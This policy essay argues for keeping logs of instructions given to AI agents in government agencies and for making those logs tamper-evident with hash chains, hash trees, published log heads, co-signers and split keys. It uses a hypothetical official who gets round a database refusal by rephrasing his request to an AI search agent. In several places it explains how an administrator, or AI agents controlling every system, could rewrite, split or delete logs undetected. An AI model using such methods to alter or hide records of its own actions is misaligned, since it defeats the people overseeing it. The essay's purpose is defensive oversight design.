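Each agency has "principal responsibility" for deciding what is a record, but its discretion is limited. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records*, agencies must treat material as a record when they can't clearly determine whether it is one. Under section 3301, the Archivist's ruling on whether something is a record binds every agency. The Archives could apparently have ruled, without new legislation, that every logged instruction to an AI agent is a federal record, but it left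 agencies to decide case by case.

Even material that qualifies may be kept only briefly. The guidance points agencies to one general schedule for *transitory* and *intermediary* records. Transitory records are needed for less than 180 days, and an agency may destroy them once it no longer needs them. Intermediary records are used to create a later record, and an agency may destroy them once that record exists. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers either kind only if it is not required to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making", a condition that the guidance's summary omits. A records officer who read only the AI guidance could therefore delete material that the schedule does not allow agencies to destroy.

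### How Reed's log could lawfully disappear

Suppose that nobody suspects Reed, and the log of his afternoon sits unread in the AI system. His agency could put it in any of several categories:

| If the agency treats the log as | It may destroy the log |
|---|---|
| Not a record | When it no longer needs the log for reference, without anyone's approval |
| A transitory record | When it no longer needs the log for business |
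| An intermediary record | Once the final record exists or business need ends, whichever is later |
| An ordinary system's audit trail | When business use ceases |
| A highly sensitive system's audit trail | Six years after the user's password changes or account closes |
| A cybersecurity event log | After 30 months |
| Part of an investigation file | When the schedule for that file allows |

A good lawyer would object to the first row. Reed used an official system to obtain intercepted communications, the agency controlled the log, and the search was part of the agency's business. The lawyer would probably win under the Archives' factors. But someone has to object before the log is deleted, and the person who classifies it works for the agency and has no reason to look at Reed's entry among millions of others.

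Calling the log a record does little to preserve it if the agency then finds it transitory. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) includes assignments, work orders and queries on electronic systems for one-time reference among its examples of transitory records. An instruction to an AI agent looks a lot like an assignment. The examples of intermediary records include queries used to create a subsequent report, which is almost exactly what Reed's search agent ran. The condition about decision-making should protect the entry, since it is the only evidence that Reed got round a refusal, but nobody can know that without reading the entry.

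The audit-trail rows come from the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023). Six years would be a real improvement, and a database of intercepted calls seems an obvious candidate, but the National Archives lets agencies decide which of their systems are sensitive enough to qualify. The schedule also excludes a system's data and content, so it may preserve the record that Reed logged in at 14:02 but not what he typed. The 30-month period is tied to a White House cybersecurity memo that doesn't bind national security systems, though agencies may choose to use the period for them.

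The summary that the assistant emailed to Reed would follow the retention schedule for emails, because the Archives gives more weight to the type of document than to the use of AI. The summary could easily be kept longer than the instruction that produced it. An investigator might then find two pages on whom Anna Brandt had been talking to, but no record of what Reed had asked for or that the database had first denied the request.

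An investigation makes the log a protected record, but without the log there may be no investigation. An official who deleted the log to obstruct an inquiry would be committing a crime, but a program that deletes every log after 60 days destroys the same evidence without anyone intending to obstruct an inquiry.

The tests also assume that documents pass between employees. Under the regulations, a draft or rough note must be kept if its writer made it available to other employees for a purpose such as approval or comment, and if it adds something unique to the understanding of the agency's decisions. In the older version of the deputy director's operation, the order went through nine people, and paper would have circulated at nearly every step. When he types the same order to an AI agent, no other employee receives anything. He may still have used the prompt "for official purposes", which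 is enough on its own to make it a record, but that is harder to prove than circulation among staff.

A smaller question is who "made" the messages that AI agents send each other. The regulations define "made" as an act of agency personnel, while the guidance refers to agencies, their employees and their contractors. A National Archives guide to scheduling uses the wider phrase "agency employees or systems". The wider reading seems better, since the statute requires only that a federal agency made the information. The Archives could settle this in a sentence, and should, because no human wrote the hand-off from Reed's assistant to the search agent.

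### The critics, and the case for the Archives

*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) makes the most direct criticism, arguing that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. This objection is hard to answer in Reed's case, where the missing record is the decision itself. *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026) goes further and claims that the public is entitled to see the prompts. It argues that because an AI's answer depends on the prompt, the data and the programming, the public should know all three, just as it may know which people helped to make a policy. Classification would defeat that claim in a secret agency, but an overseer with clearance would still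 need a record of the prompt.

Practical considerations, starting with the volume of records, support the Archives' position, though its guidance doesn't argue for them at length. In *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, Will (2026) reported that the number of AI users across the government had passed 3.4 million in May. If each of them typed ten prompts a day for 250 working days, the total would be 8.5 billion prompts a year. Disks for that much text are cheap, but staff have to classify the records, search them for freedom of information requests, and remove private or secret details before release.

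Agencies already struggle to destroy records they no longer have to keep. Nearly half told OGIS (2025), the office that monitors compliance with the Freedom of Information Act, that they had found records past their retention period that were relevant to a request. Reed's log might therefore survive through neglect, but an overseer would be unwise to rely on that, because software deletes files on time far more dependably than staff clear out paper ones.

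The Archives' best argument is the comparison to personal notes. The law has not generally treated officials' rough notes as records if nobody else saw or relied on them, and asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term is much like writing a question to oneself. If agencies kept every such question for decades, staff might stop asking or ask on their own phones, and overseers would have less to read than before.

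The comparison to a notebook works when someone is thinking aloud with a chatbot, but not when the AI acts, for example by searching intercepted calls. A better rule would be to keep records longer if the system opened restricted data, changed something or sent something to someone. Agencies could discard the rest fairly quickly, which would remove most of the 8.5 billion prompts.

Forethought proposes that Congress designate AI logs as federal records, but an agency could still call those logs transitory. To prevent this, Congress would need to set a minimum retention period in the same provision and state that shorter general schedules don't override it.

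### What Europe and Australia require

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, and agencies do not first have to decide whether a log is a record. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 19*, the companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum under Article 26(6), as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Other laws can shorten the six months, and Article 19 specifically mentions data protection law.

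None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, postponed the part that contains the logging rules. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include much police and border work. They will apply from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

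They would probably not apply to Reed's agency even then, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that an intelligence service shared with an ordinary police force might not meet the "exclusively" condition, but the service could avoid that problem by running its own copy.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* starts from nearly the opposite position to the American guidance, treating all AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. It then allows agencies to destroy most of that content, including most prompts, as routine housekeeping. Agencies must keep AI output they rely on for decisions, and may have to keep the prompts with it to show how the output came about.

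Under the Australian advice, agencies should also keep more of the prompts, sources, test results and decision criteria as they rely more on a system's decisions. If an agency can't capture the evidence that its own risk assessment requires, it should consider whether AI is suitable for the job. An American agency could adopt this approach without waiting for Congress, and it would cover Reed's search, which involved no human apart from Reed. Its weakness is that the agency assesses its own risks, with no fixed minimum like the EU's.

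### How long misconduct stays hidden

Six months may be enough to find out why a machine malfunctioned. Secret misconduct takes longer to surface, and the retention period should allow for that delay. Five well-documented American programmes give a rough idea of its length. The last two columns show what would have happened to a log entry from each programme's first day by the time the public learned of the programme.

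| Programme | Began | Exposed | Delay | Under 180 days or six months | Under 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK: telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams | 1945 | 1975, by the press and a Senate committee | 30 years | Gone | Gone |
| MKULTRA: the CIA tested drugs and methods of mind control, sometimes on people who didn't know | 1953 | 1975, by a presidential commission | 22 years | Gone | Kept |
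| COINTELPRO: the FBI disrupted domestic political groups | 1956 | 1971, by burglars who sent FBI files to newspapers | 15 years | Gone | Kept |
| The NSA's wiretapping without warrants | 2001 | 2005, by the *New York Times* | 4 years | Gone | Kept |
| The NSA's bulk collection of phone records under court orders | 2006 | 2013, by Edward Snowden's leak | 7 years | Gone | Kept |

The executive order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009 provided for automatic declassification of records after 25 years, with exceptions. The rule covered only records of permanent historical value. If an agency schedules its tasking records as temporary, it can destroy them long before anyone has to consider declassifying them.

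Each log entry has its own retention clock, so a short retention period still preserves the most recent entries. If a programme runs at a steady pace until it is exposed, the share of its log that survives is the retention period divided by the programme's age when exposed. Six months would leave 0.5/30, or under 2%, of the log for a programme as old as SHAMROCK, and 0.5/4, or about 12%, for one as old as the warrantless wiretapping. The surviving entries would also be the least useful. Investigators would want to know who ordered the programme and what the lawyers heard about it, but the entries that show this are the earliest and so are deleted first.

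To choose a period more systematically, let *h* be the chance that a hidden abuse comes to light in any given year, and assume that it stays constant. The chance that an entry made at the start still exists when the abuse surfaces, under a retention period of *R* years, is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^*R*.

The average delay in the table is a little over 15 years, which suggests an *h* of about 1/15. Keeping the log for six months then gives a 3% chance that the first order is still there. The 30 months for cybersecurity logs give 16%, six years give 34% and 25 years give 82%. To reach 95%, the agency would have to keep the log for about 43 years.

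Five famous scandals are a poor sample, and they could understate or overstate the usual delay. Programmes that are still secret can't appear in the table, so the true delays may be longer. Ordinary misuse, such as an analyst looking up a former girlfriend, probably comes out sooner in routine checks. But people exposed several of these scandals by talking or taking documents, and AI staffing reduces the number of people who can. If *h* fell by half, to 1/30, the chance of finding the first order with 25 years of retention would drop from 82% to 57%, and the agency would need to keep its logs for about 51 years to restore the 82% chance. Agencies that replace staff with AI should therefore keep records longer than they used to, unless automated checks of the logs reveal misconduct much faster than people did.

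The CIA's MKULTRA programme shows how much can depend on where a copy happens to be. In 1973 the agency's director, Richard Helms, ordered the programme's files destroyed, two years before the public heard of it. Thousands of pages survived because a different office had filed them with old financial records. The agency found them in 1977, and much of what is known about the programme comes from them.

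### The case against keeping everything for decades

A log that can still expose Reed in 2050 will also contain the name of Anna Brandt, who did nothing to deserve a place in it. By then, a hostile government might have stolen the log, or a new director might have used it as a ready-made list of people the agency once found interesting. Long retention protects people like Brandt from officials who hide what they did, but it also exposes them to misuse of the log by later officials.

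The two interests conflicted in court in 2014. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court required the NSA to delete bulk phone records after five years, to protect the privacy of the people in them. Some of those people were suing over the programme and needed the records as evidence that the government had invaded their privacy. The Justice Department asked the court to let the NSA keep the records for longer, and on March 7 the court refused, largely on privacy grounds. Three days later a federal court in San Francisco ordered the government to preserve the records, and the surveillance court then allowed the NSA to keep them.

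An agency can avoid much of this conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could keep the tasking record (who gave the instruction, its wording, the authority cited, the approvals and refusals) for 25 years or more, since it takes up little space. It could delete the 212 calls and messages on the ordinary schedule for intercepted material. An investigator could then still prove that Reed searched for a citizen without a lawyer's approval, because the rule concerns the search and not what it found. But the investigator could no longer tell whether the calls included, say, a conversation between Brandt and her doctor, so the agency should suspend deletion as soon as anyone complains.

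Brandt's name remains a problem because it is part of the instruction. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells personnel to minimise data collection and design prompts to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information. That is sensible advice for drafting a letter, but a search instruction that left out the name or number would be useless to the search agent and to an inspector.

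It would be better to replace the name and phone number with codes in the long-term copy. The codes must depend on a secret key, because a computer can quickly hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and find the one that matches a plain hash. Someone other than the agency should control the key and keep it separate from the records, or a future director could turn the codes back into names.

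## Making alteration and deletion detectable

An agency that keeps a log for 25 years could change it at any point in that time. No software can stop people from altering or destroying files on machines they control, but cryptography can make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that such changes are detectable. This protection covers only entries that reached the log, and it works only if someone outside the agency holds something to check the log against.

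### Chaining the entries

The basic tool is the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any data, from one word to a whole library, into 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

An agency could hash each entry separately and store the hashes. An inspector would then notice an edited entry, but not a missing one if an administrator had deleted its hash too. A *hash chain* closes this gap by feeding each hash into the next calculation. If H is the hash function, then

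hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

Suppose that Reed's log has three entries and an administrator later changes one word in the second, from "refused" to "allowed". The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original text | Hash stored that afternoon | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Reed asks who Anna Brandt has been talking to | 7c1e | 7c1e |
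| 2 | 14:03 Database refused the search | b04d | 58a2 |
| 3 | 14:05 Reed: "Use her phone number instead" | e93f | 1d70 |

Entry 3 fails the check even though nobody changed it, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash. The last hash in the chain, called the *log head*, depends on every entry so far. An inspector who wrote down "e93f" that afternoon could check all three entries against it years later without keeping a copy of the log.

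If the inspector wrote down nothing, the chain proves very little. The administrator can replace the stored hashes b04d and e93f with 58a2 and 1d70, and the altered log will pass every check. Rebuilding a long log takes more computing, but not much. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports about 48 microseconds per entry for a prototype logger. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a chain of a billion entries in about 13 hours.

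Signing the log doesn't solve this by itself. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It stops a hacker who lacks the key from passing off an altered log as the original, but an agency that holds the key can sign the altered log as easily as it signed the original.

### Keys that change after every entry

An older technique protects past entries from someone who takes over the logging machine later. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a logging machine that an attacker might capture and a trusted machine somewhere safer. It works as follows:

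1. The two machines share a secret starting key.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key for good.

Because hashing works in only one direction, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't work back to key 500, so they can't forge a code for any earlier entry. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log. The intruder can delete entries but can't replace them convincingly, so the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. It would also detect the deletion of the entire log, because it has a record from the first exchange that the log exists.

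Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*. It would protect against a new deputy director who arrives in March and wants to alter January's entries. He can't forge them if the machine erased January's keys and someone outside his control holds the starting key. It wouldn't help against an agency that planned to cheat from the beginning, because that agency could have saved a copy of every key.

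The technique also can't protect anything written after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a careful attacker could leave the old entries alone, work unrecorded for a few hours and then log a fake break-in. An investigator would then trust the log for the hours before the fake break-in, when the attacker was already in control.

Later designs are mostly meant to make checking faster. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe one logger, KennyLoggings, that computes a code for each entry, and another, QuickLog2, that combines all the codes into a single value. The single value is quicker to verify but makes detection coarser, which is a problem for an inquiry because it needs to know which entry changed.

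### Hash trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain also takes a lot of data. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a billion, an agency has to supply a hash for every later entry. For an entry picked at random, that is 500 million hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree and assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes those two together to get a single hash, called the log head.

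To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the agency gives the inspector the entry and an *inclusion proof* made up of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the log head. If they match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is slightly less than 2^30, so a log of that size needs

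30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* does a different job. It establishes that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. Suppose that an inspector kept the head from when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The agency sends one hash, covering entries 5 to 8, and the inspector checks that

H(old head, hash of entries 5–8) = new head.

If someone has since changed "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, the hash for the first four entries is different, and the agency can't find any value to send that satisfies the equation. Most real logs don't divide so neatly, but even for a billion entries the proof needs at most about 60 hashes, or under 2 kilobytes.

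Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million entries. They collected four million from 13 of their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times. One processor core on a 2009 computer added 1,750 entries per second, or about 55 billion a year, while signing each new head. Signing took 83% of the processing time, so moving it to another machine would raise the rate to 10,500 entries per second. The proof for a random entry averaged about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The proofs were larger than simple arithmetic suggests, partly because the prototype attached search labels to each hash.

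The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent entries, but only 32 per second for entries scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. An inspector would hardly notice the difference. The tree was 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as large as the 14-gigabyte log itself. Its size depends on the number of entries, not their length, so it would be proportionally smaller for a log of AI tasking, whose entries are longer.

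When an agency lawfully deletes old entries under a retention schedule, the gaps can look like tampering. The search labels help with this. Suppose that each entry has a label such as "keep until 2051", and that each hash in the tree carries the latest date beneath it. Once that date has passed, the agency can delete everything beneath the hash and keep only the hash and its label. An inspector can then confirm that every deleted entry had expired. In a test on four million entries, Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except the entries from one server. This took 14 seconds and left about 2% of the entries and 5% of the tree. The labels must be correct when the entries are added, and inspectors must finish any checks that need the old entries before the agency deletes them.

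Labels can also prove that a list of entries from the log is complete. If the software labels each record of a search for a citizen and copies the label to every hash above it, an overseer given a list of these searches can tell if the agency has left out Reed's.

Hash functions can become insecure over the decades that a log has to last. Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, a common choice at the time, and in 2017 other researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An agency should expect to rehash its entire log with a newer function at some point and publish the new head while the old function is still secure.

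### Publishing log heads

All these checks need a copy of an old log head that the agency can't alter. Crosby and Wallach suggest printing heads in a newspaper. A head is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries, so an agency can publish the heads of a classified log while keeping the log secret.

An inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring entry, so someone who received it could guess a short, predictable entry and test the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the agency should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. It should also publish heads at fixed intervals rather than after a set number of entries, or a foreign intelligence service could tell a busy night from a quiet one. At one head per minute, a year of heads takes up about 17 megabytes.

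The interval between publications matters because the agency can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last published head. If it publishes once a day at midnight, the deputy director has the whole evening to get the record of Reed's afternoon changed, but he has less than a minute if it publishes every minute.

Published heads also expose backdating. Suppose a lawyer approves Tuesday's searches on Friday and types "Tuesday, 14:01" in the approval field. The agency can't produce an inclusion proof for that approval under any head from Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, so the approval must have entered the log after the time typed in the field.

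Engineers give much of the routine checking to *co-signers*, outside parties that countersign log heads. The technical literature calls them witnesses, although they see none of the events. The agency sends each co-signer the new head and a consistency proof linking it to the last head that co-signer signed. The co-signer's computer signs only if the proof is valid, and it never receives the log entries. Overseers accept only heads that enough co-signers have signed. The choice of co-signers matters more than the software they run.

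They are most useful against a *split view*, in which an agency shows different logs to different overseers. For example, the inspector general might receive the true log, while the Senate committee receives a copy without the 14:05 search. Each version has valid hashes and passes every inclusion and consistency check. The two overseers can detect the difference by comparing heads for the same number of entries. If their heads come from different times, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the agency can't supply. If the agency signed both heads, the signatures prove that it kept two versions.

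Once two versions of the record have diverged, no later entry can make their heads match again, so the agency has to maintain both for as long as both overseers keep checking. Requiring co-signers makes it hard to start a second version. If each head needs signatures from three of five co-signers, two conflicting heads need six, so at least one co-signer must have signed both.

Crosby and Wallach show that the log stays tamper-evident as long as its heads reach at least one honest auditor who demands proofs. If the agency knows that nobody will ever check a particular head, it can tamper freely with the entries under it.

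Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, is a large working precedent. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that it uses Crosby and Wallach's kind of tree. Because the logs are public, a company can search them for certificates issued in its name without permission. But Anna Brandt can't look herself up in a classified log, so someone with clearance has to do it for her.

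### Loggers for AI agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues' *Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these parts for AI agents. For each step an agent takes, it records eight things: the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent relied on, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the step. The protected log contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and tool name. The recorder can encrypt the full contents and store them separately.

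None of the eight fields is meant for the words a human typed, so an agency would have to add one to record an instruction like "Use her phone number instead." The recorder also omits the model's reasoning trace by design. The paper's reasons include privacy and AI companies' contracts, which may forbid customers to log the traces. An inquiry might need a trace to work out why an agent did something, so an agency should negotiate permission to log them before it signs a contract.

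The recorder builds a hash tree for every 100 entries, chains the heads of the trees together and posts them to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often each layer of protection caught them:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published heads |
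|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the newest entry, because no later hash depends on it. The first two columns somewhat overstate how well the chain detects tampering, because the test edits left the later hashes unchanged. An administrator with control of the machine would rebuild those hashes, and then only the published heads would reveal the change.

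The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more, mainly because the recorder had to sign a head for publication. These figures come mostly from simulated work, with the rest from replays of five real coding-agent runs that contained only 38 events in total. Even so, the delay is negligible next to a model's response time.

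Posting the heads for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For a billion entries, the cost would be roughly $23,000 or $69 million. The paper recommends a blockchain for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party in advance, but accepts that other methods may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. An agency probably needs neither network, because a country can name its co-signers in law.

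*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies tamper-evident logging to the history of the model itself. Its open-source software is designed to record what data went into a model, how it performed in tests, when its settings changed, and who approved or waived each step. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice, and the bank has to use information scattered across emails and engineering tools to find out which version was running, with what settings and on whose authority.

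If the agency recorded changes to the assistant's standing instructions in a separate, unprotected file, it could erase those records later, and an inspector in Reed's case would face the same difficulty. Records of changes to the model and its instructions therefore belong in the same tree as the tasking records.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since the agency published the head. It is *complete* if it records every event it should, and *true* if the entries were accurate when the software wrote them. Hash trees and co-signers establish only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

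Entries can go missing without anyone meaning to hide them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which one program proposes actions, another checks them, a third carries them out and a fourth audits the ledger. When the programs wrote to the ledger one at a time, it captured every step. When several wrote at once, it silently lost records:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost at first | Records lost after the fix |
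|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

If eight programs were writing and the losses were independent, the chance that the records of all four important actions in Reed's case survived would be 0.6868^4, or about 22%. A hash chain built from the surviving records would pass every check.

The fix made the programs take turns and wait until each record was safely on disk, so each write took about 4.5 times as long. An agency should accept that delay. Jing also found that the software skipped damaged lines when it read the ledger, so nobody would notice them unless a separate check counted them. Even after improvements, finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 228 milliseconds. At that rate, searching a billion lines would take more than an hour, so a large agency would need a proper index as well as software that writes records reliably.

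Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries, but only if the terminal, the agents and the database each number their own events before sending them to the log. If the logging software numbers entries as they arrive, the ones that never arrive leave no gap. When the database numbers its own searches, a log that contains searches 8,114 and 8,116 but not 8,115 has a visible gap that someone has to account for. An agency that controls the database could still reuse a number, so the method works better against accidents and junior staff than against a determined director.

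Regular entries stating that nothing happened become more useful once the agency publishes its heads. If logging stops between 14:04 and 14:10, nobody can add the missing entries later, because the heads from 14:10 onwards were computed from the log without them. But these entries show only that the logger was running, so they won't reveal that one search is missing from a busy minute.

Comparing the agents' log with the database's can reveal that search. The network log provides another check, since it should show a connection between the two machines at 14:05. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly write each other's latest hashes into their logs. Someone who later wanted to remove the search from the database's log would then also have to alter the agents' log and every other log that had received a hash from either.

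A stricter approach is to run the logging software in a protected part of the processor that can certify to outsiders which program it is running. An overseer could then check that the agency hadn't swapped in a version that ignored the director's office. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that an attacker might steal the certifying key or bypass the protected part.

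It is harder for software to check whether a log entry is true. Reed cited the case number of a leak inquiry, and the log would protect a false number as well as a real one. Cryptography can at most prevent him from changing his account later.

If the agency destroys the 14:05 entry and every copy, an inspector can use the hashes to prove that something is missing, but not to recover what it was. Preventing the loss requires a copy that the agency can't erase. Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once disks and paper, and recall that Clifford Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. If a copy of a destroyed entry later turns up in a forgotten backup or a journalist's inbox, an inspector can still use the old hashes to check whether it is genuine.

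Whether comparing logs reveals tampering also depends on who runs the systems. In an older agency, separate teams usually ran the database, the network and the terminals, so a cover-up needed help from all three. An AI-staffed agency might give one administrator, or one group of AI agents, control of everything. Either could remove the 14:05 search from all the logs before the next head went out, and the logs would still agree with one another.

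## Choosing who holds the records and who can enforce the rules

The obvious protection against an administrator who controls all of an agency's logs is a copy that the administrator can't reach, so the agency can't be the only *custodian*, the body that physically holds the records and controls the keys to them. Under American law, the agency usually is the only custodian. The National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Records Management Contacts* (2026) reminds agencies that they run their own records programmes and hand over permanent records on the date set in an approved schedule. Until then, the law doesn't require anyone else to have a copy.

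### What each custodian could do

| Custodian | Could it destroy the log? | Could it read the log? | Who can give it orders or replace its head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Yes | Yes | Its director and the president |
| The AI vendor | Yes, if the contract lets it keep a copy at all | Yes, unless the agency encrypts the copy | The agency, through the contract |
| The National Archives | Its own copy | Yes, through cleared staff | The president |
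| An inspector general | Its own copy | Yes | The president, and on some matters the agency's director |
| The surveillance court | Its own copy | Yes | Nobody in the executive branch |
| A legislative committee | Its own copy | Yes | Its chair and the majority party |
| Several bodies with a split key | Only if they all delete their copies, or enough of them destroy their parts of the key | Only if enough of them cooperate | No one person, if Congress chooses them well |

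An inspector general seems well suited to the role because the office already has cleared staff inside the agency, but inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. A new independent board might be no safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, as Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, notes in a newsletter on government secrecy.

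The National Archives has the expertise, but the volume of AI agents' logs would strain it. The Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection in 2024 (Melendez, 2026, *History depends on records that weren't built to last*). A single agency with 10,000 AI agents would produce about 175 terabytes of logs a year, which would raise that intake by more than a third.

The president can't dismiss federal judges, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already handles secret files. But its judges might reasonably object to running an archive, especially one full of evidence for cases they may later have to decide.

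A congressional committee is outside the executive branch, but its chair may belong to the president's party and not want to examine the records. Giving Congress custody would also invite a constitutional challenge. In a 1977 case about President Nixon's papers and tapes, the Supreme Court reasoned that keeping them within the executive branch was less intrusive than giving them to Congress or some outside agency. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on this reasoning in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), a case about the current president's records. The reasoning applies less directly to an agency that Congress created, and a sealed copy that Congress couldn't open by itself would be even less intrusive.

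### Why vendors are weak custodians

The company that supplies the AI model can't be relied on to hold the records, even though it is outside the agency and every prompt passes through its model. Under the zero-retention contracts that Forethought describes, it has nothing to give an investigator. If an agency runs the model on its own isolated computers, the company never receives the prompts. The agency is also the customer, so it can write a deletion clause into the contract and take its business elsewhere if the company objects.

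A demand to preserve records is useful only if the company holds them. In October 2025 two House Democrats, Garcia and Subramanyam (2025), told X Corp., which runs the social network X, to preserve anything relevant to their investigation of officials' use of unauthorised messaging platforms. The demand was worth making because they believed X had the messages. The same letter to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, would probably have been pointless, because Signal stores messages only on users' devices. A vendor with a zero-retention contract would likewise have no stored records to preserve.

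A vendor that keeps no text could still record the time, size and hash of each request and send these to an overseer, if the contract allowed it. If the agency later deleted Reed's instruction from its log, the vendor's list would contain a request missing from the log. This only works if the vendor's systems handle the request, and somebody has to negotiate for it before the agency signs.

### Splitting the key

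No candidate is trustworthy enough to hold a readable log alone, but several can share one. The agency keeps its working log and, as it writes each entry, sends an encrypted copy to outside custodians. The decryption key is split into five shares, any three of which are enough to read the copy.

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two don't. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms

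f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

It gives the five holders f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and erases the formula. The key is f(0). The first three holders can recover it by calculating

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7,

and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

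Opening the log takes three holders, so blocking it also takes three, since any two who refuse leave three who can go ahead. To see why the middle number is attractive, suppose that each holder has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper opening and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one, and that they decide independently. A single custodian with the whole key would then fail 10% of the time in each direction. With five holders, the chances are:

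| Shares needed | Chance of an improper opening | Chance that a proper opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

This safeguard depends heavily on the holders being independent of each other. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones, and planned to split the key to each chip between an office in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Using the key required both halves, but both departments answered to the same president.

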